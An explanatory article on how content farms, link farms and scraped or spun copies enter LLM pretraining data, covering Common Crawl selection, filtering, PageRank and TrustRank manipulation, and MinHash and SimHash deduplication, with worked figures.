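# Content farms and synthetic page metadata in pretraining data

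## How web pages become training data, and what content farms add to them

A content farm is a website or network of websites that mass-produces cheap pages to earn advertising money or rank high in search results. Publishers were running such sites well before anyone trained a chatbot. The pages matter for language models because the models learn mostly from web text that software collects in bulk, including text from content farms.

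Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to make the token that came next more probable. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the collection. Every occurrence weighs the same, so text that appears more often becomes more probable. Suppose nine pages give 1932 as the year a bridge opened and one page gives 1931. If nothing else distinguishes the pages, the model predicts that text best by giving 1932 a probability of 0.9. The same would be true if 1931 were correct and all nine pages had copied one writer's mistake.

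### From web page to training text

An invented example is "How to get candle wax out of a tablecloth", a page on a how-to site that sells advertising. A crawler has to fetch the page before a model can train on it. Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has kept a free archive of web pages since 2008. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 used it. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

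Common Crawl chooses pages from a database of addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Each host (one web address such as en.wikipedia.org, with all the pages under it) gets a score for how closely links connect it to the rest of the web. A higher score brings more of the host's pages into the crawl, and pages that the crawler has not fetched lately get extra points. Nobody judges what the pages say, but staff do step in against spam, partly because a crawler can get stuck in a network of interlinked junk pages. The director told Baack about a crawler that spent 80% of its effort on one network of parked domains full of pages selling blenders. A single crawl is still a small sample of the web. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, with about a third of the addresses new to the archive.

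The archive holds each page's raw HTML and, separately, a rough plain-text version. Builders of training collections tend to extract their own text from the HTML because the plain-text version is cluttered with menus and notices. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on the two versions, and the model trained on freshly extracted text scored better on benchmarks. Extraction also discards most of the page's labels. A comparison table in *CORTEX* (2026) lists four well-known open collections, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, as extracting no metadata. *CORTEX* also reports that Resiliparse, a common extraction tool, does not reliably recover publication dates. The name of the wax article's author may reach the model as ordinary words if it is printed in the body text, but it is lost if it appears only in the page's code.

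Next, a small classifier predicts each page's language, and FineWeb keeps a page only if its score for English is at least 0.65. Crude rules that take little compute then drop pages that have blocklisted addresses, are very short or very long, are full of symbols, or repeat themselves. One widely used rule requires only that a page contain at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight, including "the", "and" and "with". The wax article passes these rules easily because they test form, and its form is fine. Deduplication then keeps only one or a few copies of identical or nearly identical texts.

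A quality classifier scores what is left. The one in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, was trained on good examples that include chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a forum for simple explanations. Its bad examples were a sample of web text that had already passed the rules. A patient explanation of how to remove wax resembles a forum answer more than most web pages do, so it could plausibly score well. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a text will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark results. A text can therefore rate as high quality even if its advice is bad and its author is made up.

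Finally, the builders mix the remaining pages with other sources. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then decided how much to draw from each of the 480 bins, repeating some of the highest-scoring text. Web pages made up 76.1% of the training tokens, and academic PDFs and code made up most of the rest.

Very little web text passes all the filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the standard filters on samples of the DCLM pool, which is 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. The rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier open collection, include an English filter and left 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, left 2.1%. The largest single loss is text in other languages, so the missing 98% is not all junk. Of the English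 text, a little under half passes the RefinedWeb rules, and about a sixth of that survives deduplication and the quality classifier.

*Olmo 3* counts documents instead of tokens, and its figures show where they go:

| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After blocklist, rules and English filter | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
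| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Web documents in the final mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Exact copies account for two thirds of the documents that passed the rules, but that share would overstate the amount of plagiarism. About half of the addresses in each Common Crawl snapshot were already in earlier snapshots, so pooling 104 snapshots collects the same page many times.

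Dataset builders also choose how strict the rules are. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, first removed exact copies, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites removed only about 5% of those. Their relaxed rules then kept 34.2 billion documents, where the traditional thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion. They loosened the rules because the old ones discarded mathematics and technical writing, accepting that more poor pages would reach the next filter, which cut the total to 23.2 billion.

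### What the farms put on the web

Content farms get their pages in several ways, and one farm may use all of them. Google Search's spam policies are a good list of these methods.

A *link farm* is a group of pages or sites that link to one another to raise the search ranking of some of them. For example, forty plumbing blogs with one owner would be a link farm if each linked to the same three shops in its footer. This works because search engines count links as a sign of importance.

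A *scraped copy* is a page whose text came from another site, unchanged or lightly altered. Google's examples include copies in which a program has replaced words with synonyms.

*Generated filler* is text that a program makes to fill a page. The program may be a language model, a translator, a word spinner (software that swaps in synonyms) or a plain template. Li and colleagues found template pages, such as tax calculators for different jurisdictions, in clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents that differed in little except the numbers. The Ohio page may be useful to a taxpayer in Ohio, but it adds very little for a model that has already trained on the pages for the other forty-nine states.

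*Page metadata* is the information that a page or its address carries about its origin, such as author, date, publisher, type of article and domain name. "Dr Anna Weiss, Health Desk, 12 May 2024" is metadata. If a program invented Dr Weiss and dated the page with the day it ran, the line is *synthetic metadata*, which doesn't correspond to any true author, date or publisher. A domain name can mislead even when nobody has invented anything. Google gives the example of casino content on a site that once belonged to an elementary school and still has the same address and old links pointing to it.

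### Why anyone makes such pages

Demand Media, a California company that started in 2006, illustrates how content farms made money. Its software found popular search terms and, according to WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, matched them against keywords that advertisers were paying for. Freelancers wrote articles on the resulting topics for $15 to $20 each (Mangalindan, 2011, *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*). Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes an executive telling Wired magazine that the company's most valuable topic was "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?" The executive said that advertisers bid $15 or $20 a click for the phrase "donate a car", and that 17% of people click on an ad when they see the word "car". On those figures, a hundred visitors are worth $255 to $340 before Google takes its share. An ordinary title must have earned far less, but an article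 could go on earning for years after the company paid the writer once.

Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) described Demand Media's strategy as producing content for less than advertisers would pay, then greatly increasing the volume. The company's IPO filing put output at more than 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. That is consistent with the 2 million articles a year that an analyst cited to Mangalindan. Revenue for 2010 was $253 million, part of it from a separate domain-name business. Google's advertising arrangements supplied 26% of revenue in the first half of that year, according to filing figures reported in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO*, so the company depended on Google for money as well as readers.

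On 24 February 2011 Google changed how it ranked pages. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and would lower the rankings of sites that add little for users or copy from others. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011), which announced the change's extension beyond English that August, calls it Panda.

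The first version of Google's update, in February 2011, seems to have missed the biggest target. *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011) cited Sistrix figures that showed no damage to eHow, Demand Media's main site, while rivals such as Mahalo fell. eHow's audience shrank later, from 70.5 million American visitors in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. By November 2011, freelancers who had once been able to choose from tens of thousands of assignments a day told Mangalindan that they saw 500, sometimes 150. Google could also check the February update against the sites that users of its browser had chosen to block, which a web archive does not record. If eHow got past Google at first, such pages should be even harder to catch with a filter that uses only the text.

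Google has since widened its rules. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies against reusing expired domains for their old reputation, placing outside content on a respected site to borrow its rank, and "scaled content abuse". The scaled-content policy replaced a rule on automatically generated content, which, in the wording that Search Engine Journal quotes, covered only text produced by a program. The current version covers any mass of pages whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created", so it applies to pages written by freelancers as well as those generated by a language model. This definition is sensible but awkward to use when building a training collection, because it depends on the publisher's purpose, and extracted text is poor evidence of that.

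Sites that Google penalizes rank lower or disappear from its search results, but their pages can stay on the web. Common Crawl chooses pages by links and can still fetch them, and collections like CuraWeb go back to snapshots from 2013. Web publishers also increasingly have an incentive to target the models themselves. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Common Crawl told businesses in a 2025 blog post that a presence in AI training data was becoming as vital as search rank.

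### What harm they could do

The most obvious possible harm is wasted computing power. Training on a token takes the same amount whether it comes from a textbook or from the three-hundred-thousandth tax calculator, and a builder who can train on only a limited number of tokens would rather use the textbook. How much this matters may depend on how much computing power is available, since Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered text.

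Distorted frequencies are a separate concern, and a bigger computing budget would not obviously correct them. In the bridge example, nine pages outnumbered one. On the open web, the number of pages that make a claim depends partly on what advertisers pay for the search term and on how many sites copied the first answer, and neither has much to do with whether the claim is true. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text that looks just like good text could do damage, and say they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. But they mainly measured how well a model predicts other text, and occasional wrong dates would barely affect that result.

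Farm pages may also give misleading cues about sources. If text under a named doctor's byline or at a university's address is more accurate than average, a model could learn to treat such labels as signs of reliability. That would be useful as long as the labels were genuine, but content farms can fake them with synthetic metadata at almost no cost. The damage depends on how much models rely on bylines, dates and addresses, and on how many of those labels remain after extraction.

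## Link farms and the use of links to judge pages

A publisher can put any byline or date on its own page, but links to that page are harder to fake because they normally sit on other people's sites. Search engines have treated such links as evidence of a page's worth since the late 1990s. Link farms fake this evidence by linking between sites with the same owner. Links affect training data when crawlers use them to help choose which pages to fetch, and researchers have also tried using them to pick the best pages from a finished crawl.

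### How a farm raises a PageRank score

PageRank, the link score on which Google built its search engine, describes a surfer who clicks at random. With probability c (the damping factor, usually 0.85), the surfer follows a random link on the current page. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a page drawn at random from all N pages on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there:

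PR(v) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ PR(u)/out(u)

The sum runs over every page u that links to page v, and out(u) is the number of links on u. Each page receives a small baseline, t = (1 − c)/N, even if no page links to it. It passes on 85% of its score, in equal shares, to the pages it links to.

A farm works by collecting baselines. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out an optimal design for a spammer who has one target page to promote and k helper pages to do it with. Every helper links to the target and to nothing else, the target links back to the helpers, and any links from outside point at the target. Call the target's score x and the score that arrives from outside L. Each helper has its own baseline plus its share of what the target passes on, which makes t + cx/k. The target has its baseline, the outside inflow, and 85% of the score of all k helpers:

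x = t + L + ck(t + cx/k) = L + t(1 + ck) + c²x

Solving for x gives

x = (L + t(1 + ck)) / (1 − c²)

With c = 0.85, 1,000 helpers and no outside links, the target scores 851t/0.2775, or about 3,070 times the baseline t, which is the score of a page that nobody links to. The target's score is about 460/N, and the average page scores at most 1/N, so the target has at least 460 times the average score.

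Much of this comes from the target's links back to the helpers. If the target linked to nothing, it would score only 851t. Linking back returns part of its score to the helpers, which pass it to the target again, and this loop multiplies the target's score by 1/(1 − c²), or 3.6. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, although it scores just as high if it links back to only one or some of the helpers. Links between helpers lower the target's score, as do links from the farm to real sites.

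Two farms can gain by cooperating. Suppose each has 1,000 helpers, and each target replaces its links to the helpers with one link to the other target. Each target's score then rises from about 460/N to 851/N. The combined score of all the pages stays the same, so the targets gain exactly what the helpers lose, and the spammers don't care about the helpers' rank.

A link from a popular page can replace many helpers. If a spammer posts one of the 100 links on a message board page with a score of 10,000/N, that link passes on 85/N. A helper contributes 0.1275/N, so the link is worth about 670 helpers. It is also much cheaper, because helpers cost money to host and maintain.

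Link manipulation worked on the real web. *Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) cites an experiment that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank. Eleven of the top 20 were pornographic pages that had got there this way.

### Giving the baseline only to trusted sites

A link farm depends on PageRank giving every page a baseline score, however worthless the page. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) kept the PageRank formula but gave the baseline only to a short list of sites that a person had checked. All other sites start at zero and can gain trust only through links.

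For a farm, t is now zero and the formula becomes x = L/(1 − c²), which doesn't depend on the number of helpers. A spammer with no link from the trusted part of the web scores zero, whether they have one helper or a million. The loop through the helpers still multiplies any incoming trust by 3.6, so the spammer's remaining option is to get links from good sites.

TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, but spammers can create exceptions in several ways. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) lists comments on unmoderated blogs, entries in carelessly run web directories, and expired domains that old links still point to. A spammer can also build a honey pot, a set of useful pages that attract genuine links and contain hidden links to the spam. Copies of Unix documentation were one example in 2004. TrustRank limits the damage because trust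 shrinks with each link it passes through and a page splits its trust among all its links, but a link from a trusted site with few other links would still be valuable to a spammer.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find good starting points, they ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favors sites whose links lead to many others. Spam sites also ranked high, because spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large volunteer-maintained list of websites. The researchers therefore removed sites that no major directory listed, checked 1,250 of the rest by hand, and kept 178, each with an identifiable institution or company behind it.

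To compare PageRank with TrustRank, the researchers sorted the sites by PageRank and divided the list into 20 buckets, each with the same total PageRank. Gyöngyi examined 50 sites from each bucket, and 748 of the 1,000 were usable. Almost 20% of the second bucket, which held the sites ranked 87th to 751st, was spam. In the ninth and tenth buckets, 50% was spam. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five buckets contained virtually no spam.

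Further down the list, TrustRank was much worse at separating good sites from spam. Accepting the top ten buckets would have kept 55% of the good sites in the sample, but 14% of the accepted sites would still have been spam, compared with 18% of the whole sample. Over 13 million sites, more than 40% of the total, had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds. This matters little for a search engine, where such sites rank at the bottom anyway, but a dataset builder who deleted everything with zero trust would lose every honest site that nobody had linked to. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) points out that the method also favors communities with many members among the seeds.

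Anti-TrustRank starts from known spam pages and follows links backward, on the reasoning that a page linking to spam is probably spam itself. The calculation assigns the baseline to the spam seeds and reverses every link, so a high score suggests that a page is spam. This should work well close to the seeds. In the farm above, if the target is a seed, all 1,000 helpers link directly to it and have little other reason to exist. The evidence is weak several steps out, because the chain will sooner or later pass through a legitimate message board where somebody posted a spam link.

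*PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) shows how imprecise link-based spam detection can be. On a labeled collection of British websites, Fercoq set each method to catch 80% of the spam and measured its precision, the share of flagged pages that really were spam. TrustRank, with low scores counted as spam, had a precision of 0.30. Anti-TrustRank had 0.13, meaning that about seven of every eight pages it flagged were not spam. Fercoq's own method, MaxRank, reached 0.87. It uses trusted and spam seeds together and chooses which links to ignore, with a penalty for each one it drops.

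### Combining links with text

Castillo and colleagues asked how much links help identify spam beyond what can be learned from the text. They used a May 2006 crawl of the .uk domain with 77.9 million pages on about 11,400 hosts and more than 3 billion links. Volunteers spent about five minutes on each host they labeled, marking it as normal, borderline or spam. The researchers then computed 140 link measurements for each host, including PageRank and TrustRank, and 96 text measurements, such as how much the text compresses and how many popular search terms it contains. They trained decision trees to predict the label from these measurements.

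The F-measure in the table is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of spam caught. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Evidence used by Castillo and colleagues | Spam hosts caught | Normal hosts wrongly flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% | 0.659 |
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% | 0.683 |
| Links and text | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |
| Links, text and neighbors' predictions | 85.2% | 6.1% | 0.750 |
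| The same, with a second pass | 88.4% | 6.3% | 0.763 |

Judging hosts by their links caught more spam than judging them by their text, but it also wrongly flagged more hosts. Using both caught almost the same share of spam as using links alone, and cut the number of wrongly flagged hosts by more than a third.

The last two rows use predictions about a host's neighbors, the hosts it links to or receives links from. After a first round of predictions, the researchers averaged the predictions for each host's neighbors, gave the classifier that average as an extra measurement, and trained it again. This helped because spam hosts got most of their links from other spam hosts, while for more than three quarters of normal hosts, spam made up less than a fifth of the labeled hosts linking to them. The neighbors' average became the most informative measurement.

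One cluster in the data consisted of 17 hosts with names such as www.jewellery.cheapcat.co.uk and www.garden.cheapcat.co.uk. The volunteers labeled six spam and two normal, and left the rest unlabeled. www.fashion-women.cheapcat.co.uk and www.fashion-men.cheapcat.co.uk should probably have the same label, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Even the best version would be a rough tool for deleting pages. Its F-measure and catch rate together imply that about a third of the hosts it flagged were normal. The false alarm rate among commercial sites is probably higher than 6.3%, because the collection includes 3,106 hosts under addresses like .ac.uk and .police.uk that were labeled normal without anyone checking them, and such hosts are fairly easy to tell from spam. Castillo and colleagues note that a user can make the classifier more cautious, but it will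 then miss more spam.

The text measurements reached an F-measure of only 0.683, whereas nearly the same set had reached 0.877 on another collection in earlier research. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the spam in their crawl read much more like ordinary pages. That was in 2006, when spammers who wanted fluent text had to copy it or pay someone to write it. Language models now produce fluent filler for almost nothing, so simple text statistics should be even weaker, which is a reason to keep the link evidence.

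### The link score that guides Common Crawl

The score that helps Common Crawl decide how many pages to fetch from each host is harmonic centrality:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links needed to get from host u to host v, and the sum covers every host u other than v. A host that links directly to v adds 1, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to v adds nothing. A high score means a surfer can get to v from most of the web in a few clicks.

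An owner of many linked hosts can raise this score in two ways. The more obvious way is to link them all to a target, which adds only 1 point per host. A thousand hosts would add 1,000 points, which is very little on a web with millions of hosts.

The other way is to get a single link from a well-connected site and spread the benefit across the farm. Suppose that 10 million hosts are each three links away from a popular forum, and a spammer posts a link there to a target host that has no other incoming links. The target is now four links away from each of the 10 million hosts, so it gains 10 million × 1/4, or 2.5 million points. If it links to 1,000 other hosts in the farm, each of those is five links away and gains 2 million points. PageRank would have divided the forum's contribution among the 1,000 hosts. Here the points depend only on distance, so one outside link can raise the whole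 farm's scores almost as much as the target's. The crawler can also follow the target's links to every other host in the farm.

Counting all the pages on a host as one still lets a domain's owner inflate the total, because subdomains are free to create and each one counts as a separate host. Gyöngyi and colleagues gave the example of a site with thousands of addresses like buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case.camerasx.com, all leading to the same machine. Scoring whole domains would prevent this, but every blog on a shared platform would then get the same score.

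Harmonic centrality is still a reasonable way to spread a crawl over the web, but a high score shows only that a host is easy to reach.

### Whether link scores find good training text

The researchers who built DCLM, the large open collection from the first section, tried using PageRank to select pages from a finished crawl. They trained models on pages from different PageRank bands, and *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that no band beat a random sample.

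At the crawling stage, choosing pages by their incoming links may work worse than choosing at random. *Craw4LLM* (2025) compared ways of deciding which page to fetch next, measuring each against an ideal selection from a much larger pool. Fetching the pages with the most incoming links first gave a model 69.5% of the ideal performance, compared with 78.1% for fetching pages at random and 95.3% for following a text classifier's scores. According to Badoni and colleagues, the classifier-guided crawler matched the usual method after fetching 21% as many pages. That would save websites a lot of traffic and save the builder money.

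Badoni and colleagues developed WebGraphMix, which scores 13.9 million Common Crawl hosts by betweenness, a measure of how often a host lies on the shortest path of links between two others. It fills half the training set from the highest-scoring hosts and half from the lowest, leaving out the middle. They also tried Katz centrality, which counts all the paths leading to a host and gives long ones less weight. For each recipe, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens and tested it on 23 tasks.

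| How Badoni and colleagues chose the pages | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.8% |
| Highest eigenvector centrality (a close relative of PageRank) | 39.6% |
| Highest Katz centrality | 39.2% |
| Lowest Katz centrality | 40.5% |
| Half highest, half lowest betweenness | 41.4% |
| Quality classifier alone | 42.3% |
| Quality classifier with betweenness, half and half | 43.8% |

Choosing well-linked hosts did slightly worse than choosing at random, in line with the DCLM result. Choosing poorly linked hosts did slightly better, and the half-and-half mix did better still. A classifier that uses only the text beat every recipe that used links alone.

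The 1.6-point gain from the mix may be partly luck. With models a third of the size, the best mix gained only 0.1 points. The Katz results also look noisy. The score was 40.5% with no central pages, 39.5% when they made up a quarter of the mix, 40.8% at half and 41.0% at three quarters. It is hard to see why a quarter would be worse than both none and half. If chance can move a result by a point, the best of several mixtures will look good even if the mixing does very little.

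All 18 combinations of links and the classifier that Badoni and colleagues report beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but it is not clear that the links caused the gain. The best recipe in effect ranks pages by quality plus centrality for one half of the mix, and by quality minus centrality for the other. Most hosts have a betweenness centrality below 0.00001, while the classifier's quality score runs from 0 to 1. Unless the researchers rescaled the centralities first, the quality score would decide nearly every choice in both halves, and the gain would be unexplained.

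None of these experiments measured how well link scores remove content farms. Badoni and colleagues started from text that had already gone through standard filters and deduplication, which had probably removed the crudest spam. A link score might help more on a raw crawl, which contains more spam.

### Why popularity is a poor guide to training text

A search engine uses link scores to help rank the pages that match a query. Someone who asks how to get wax out of a tablecloth needs one good answer, so it does no harm if the engine ignores the other thousand pages on the subject. A training collection has no query and needs millions of pages that differ from one another, so a tenth popular page about candle wax adds little if the collection already has nine.

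Without a query, a link score mostly favors sites that many others link to, for whatever reason. In the host graph that Badoni and colleagues used, facebook.com has the highest betweenness of the hosts they list, about eight times that of the English Wikipedia. Many sites link to Facebook because they have a page there, and few mean to recommend its writing. Gyöngyi and colleagues found 13 sites in their sample that had no useful content and owed their high PageRank entirely to automatic links from banner ads. Host-level scoring also gives every page the score of its host, so a careful explanation of tax law on Facebook gets the same score as a birthday greeting.

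Some useful information appears only on sites with few incoming links. A fact on a popular site has probably spread to many other pages, so the training data will include it anyway, but the rules of a local sports league may exist only on one site with two incoming links. The results fit this explanation, though the differences are small. On tests of science and factual knowledge, models trained on pages from the hosts with the lowest betweenness scored 35.4%, compared with 34.2% for random pages and 33.9% for pages from the hosts with the highest betweenness.

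Farms are also found among hosts with very low betweenness. Badoni and colleagues give five examples of such hosts, including a company that makes dance films, a personal site with creative writing, and riomardesigns.com, which they list as a source of niche travel-health advice. That subject is odd for a site with that name, and the mismatch might mean that the domain expired and was reused for new content.

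PageRank alone sometimes cannot distinguish a farm's helper pages from honest, obscure ones. When two farms cooperate as described above, each helper scores exactly the baseline t, the same as a genuine page with no incoming links. Search engines can mostly ignore the helpers because hardly anyone sees pages ranked that low. In a training collection, however, helpers count as much as any other text, and there may be a thousand of them for every target. A builder who wants rare facts from little-known sites must use other evidence, such as the text or the sites each page links to, to tell the dance company from the helper.

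## Scraped copies and how duplicates are found

A link score may not separate a farm page from a legitimate but obscure one. Another clue is that the farm's text may also appear elsewhere. Copies are common on the web. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, downloaded 150 million pages every week for 11 weeks and found that 29.2% were very similar to other pages. Many of those copies were surely legitimate, since newspapers run the same agency stories and software projects mirror their manuals. Deduplication removes both legitimate and deceptive copies, and it catches some kinds far more reliably than others.

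### Kinds of copy

The simplest scrapers republish articles unchanged. A program can find these exact copies by computing a hash of each text (a short number that depends on every character) and looking for equal hashes. This method misses a copy that differs by even one comma, because the change produces a different hash.

Many scrapers keep the article but put their own menus, notices and links around it. Others change only a few details. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found two copies of a news report that differed only in their openings, "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one and "(AP)" in the other. They also found two pages with almost the same text, one selling flights from Halifax to Basel and the other selling flights from Maui to Dubrovnik.

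A spun copy has the same content in different words. A language model can go further than a word spinner and rewrite every sentence.

A program can also stitch a page together from fragments of many others. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes many spam pages on a handful of servers in Germany. Software had assembled them from a large collection of well-formed German sentences, so each sentence read well even though the page was junk.

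### How MinHash finds near-copies

The usual method for finding near-copies goes back to 1997, when Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined a measure of how alike two documents are. The first step is to list each document's shingles, which are all its runs of w consecutive words. For w = 2, "a rose is a rose is a rose" has three different shingles: "a rose", "rose is" and "is a". The similarity of documents A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

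s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles (runs of consecutive words) they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts combined. With two-word shingles, "A rose is a rose is a rose" contains three distinct shingles. "A rose is a flower which is a rose" contains the same three and three others, so the similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. With three-word shingles, it falls to 3/7. Longer shingles make the measure more sensitive to word order, but also to small edits.

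Computing s for every pair of pages on the web would take far too long. MinHash replaces each page with a short list of numbers from which a program can estimate s. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Every shingle that appears on either page is equally likely to have the smallest number. If that shingle is on both pages, the program keeps the same number for both, and otherwise it keeps different ones. The probability of a match is therefore s. Broder kept several of the smallest numbers from one random ordering, whereas dataset builders now typically keep one number from each of many hash functions.

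The builder must still avoid comparing every pair of lists, and banding solves this. The program divides each list into b bands of r numbers and looks for pages that agree on a whole band. The chance of agreeing on all r numbers in one band is s^r, so the chance of agreeing on at least one band is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. Two pages with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 match on a given band with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.168. The chance that they match on none of the 14 bands is 0.832¹⁴, or 0.076, so the program finds the pair about 92% of the time. It finds 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75, but only 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

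More hashes make the cutoff sharper. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes, which find 99.5% of pairs at s = 0.8 and 0.04% at s = 0.5. Penedo and colleagues accepted a less sharp cutoff to save computing power and storage.

### What escapes

Suppose the article on candle wax has 504 words, which makes 500 five-word shingles. If a scraper adds 125 shingles' worth of its own menus and notices, the copy has s = 500/625 = 0.8, and FineWeb's settings will probably detect it. If the scraper adds 500, s drops to 0.5 and those settings will probably miss the copy, even though it contains the whole article. Good text extraction makes such copies easier to detect because it removes much of the added material before the comparison.

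Light rewriting is even more effective at hiding a copy. Changing one word replaces the five shingles that contain it with new ones. If a spinner changes k words in a page of 500 shingles, all at least five words apart, the Jaccard similarity between the copy and the original is s = (500 − 5k)/(500 + 5k).

| Words changed out of 504 | Similarity s | Chance that FineWeb's settings find the pair |
|---|---|---|
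| 10 | 0.82 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.54 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

If 4% of its words are changed, a scraped copy is more likely than not to escape duplicate detection. A copy made by an article spinner that changes every tenth word will almost certainly escape, although any reader would recognize the article. Copies also escape detection in practice, as happened with one Slovak content farm.

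Spinning the same article a hundred times is riskier for the farm because matches chain together. If page A matches C and B matches C, Penedo and colleagues put all three in one cluster, even if A and B don't match. If any two of the hundred versions have a similarity of 0.5, each version matches about five of the other 99 on average, which is probably enough to link most of the hundred.

Many builders add a check that would break those links. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also uses 14 bands of 8, but accepts a pair only if its estimated similarity is above 0.8. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. These checks keep legitimate pages that happen to match, but they also keep spun versions that would otherwise be removed.

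Stitched pages are even harder to detect, because each source contributes only a small part of the page. Broder defined a separate measure for this called containment, the share of one document's shingles that also appear in another. Banding doesn't detect containment. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on a collection of old Polish texts, tested 2,944 documents that MinHash deduplication had kept. For about 6% of them, at least half of the document also appeared elsewhere in the collection.

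A collection's size can also force its builder to miss copies. The *Olmo 3* team divided its documents into 32 parts and looked for near-copies within each part. If the split was random, a page and its only near-copy had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part, so nearly all such pairs remained. The process would have reduced a template with 100,000 matching versions to about 32, one in each part.

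### From search engines to training data

Duplicate pages were a problem for search engines before they were a problem for pretraining data. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues clustered 30 million pages that AltaVista had collected in April 1996. Comparing every pair of pages would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons. At a 50% similarity threshold, about 12.3 million of the pages fell into clusters with at least one other page. Broder and colleagues suggested grouping similar search results and letting the user choose a version.

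*Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes a different method, SimHash, for use at Google. A crawler wastes effort if it treats a page as new because an advertisement or timestamp has changed. SimHash reduces each page to a 64-bit fingerprint. It hashes every word or phrase on the page to 64 bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the weighted majority of the hash bits in that position, with more important words given more weight. A small edit changes few of the fingerprint's bits, so near-copies can be found by looking for fingerprints that almost match. At eight bytes a page, the fingerprints of 8 billion pages take up 64 gigabytes.

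According to Penedo and colleagues, OpenAI used MinHash to find duplicates in GPT-3's web data, and the builders of ROOTS, an open multilingual collection, used SimHash.

Lee and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that deduplication matters for language models. They examined C4, a collection of 360 million web documents whose builders had already removed repeated paragraphs. Using MinHash, they still flagged 3.04% of the documents as near-duplicates, including one cluster of 250,933 documents. One garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in C4.

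"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One was trained on C4 as it was, another on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and the third on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one pass through the training data, tokens in 50-token passages copied exactly from that data made up 1.926% of the first model's output, 0.189% of the second's and 0.138% of the third's. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a text that was repeated in C4, the first model closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. Deduplication didn't make the models noticeably worse at predicting text that had no copies in the training data.

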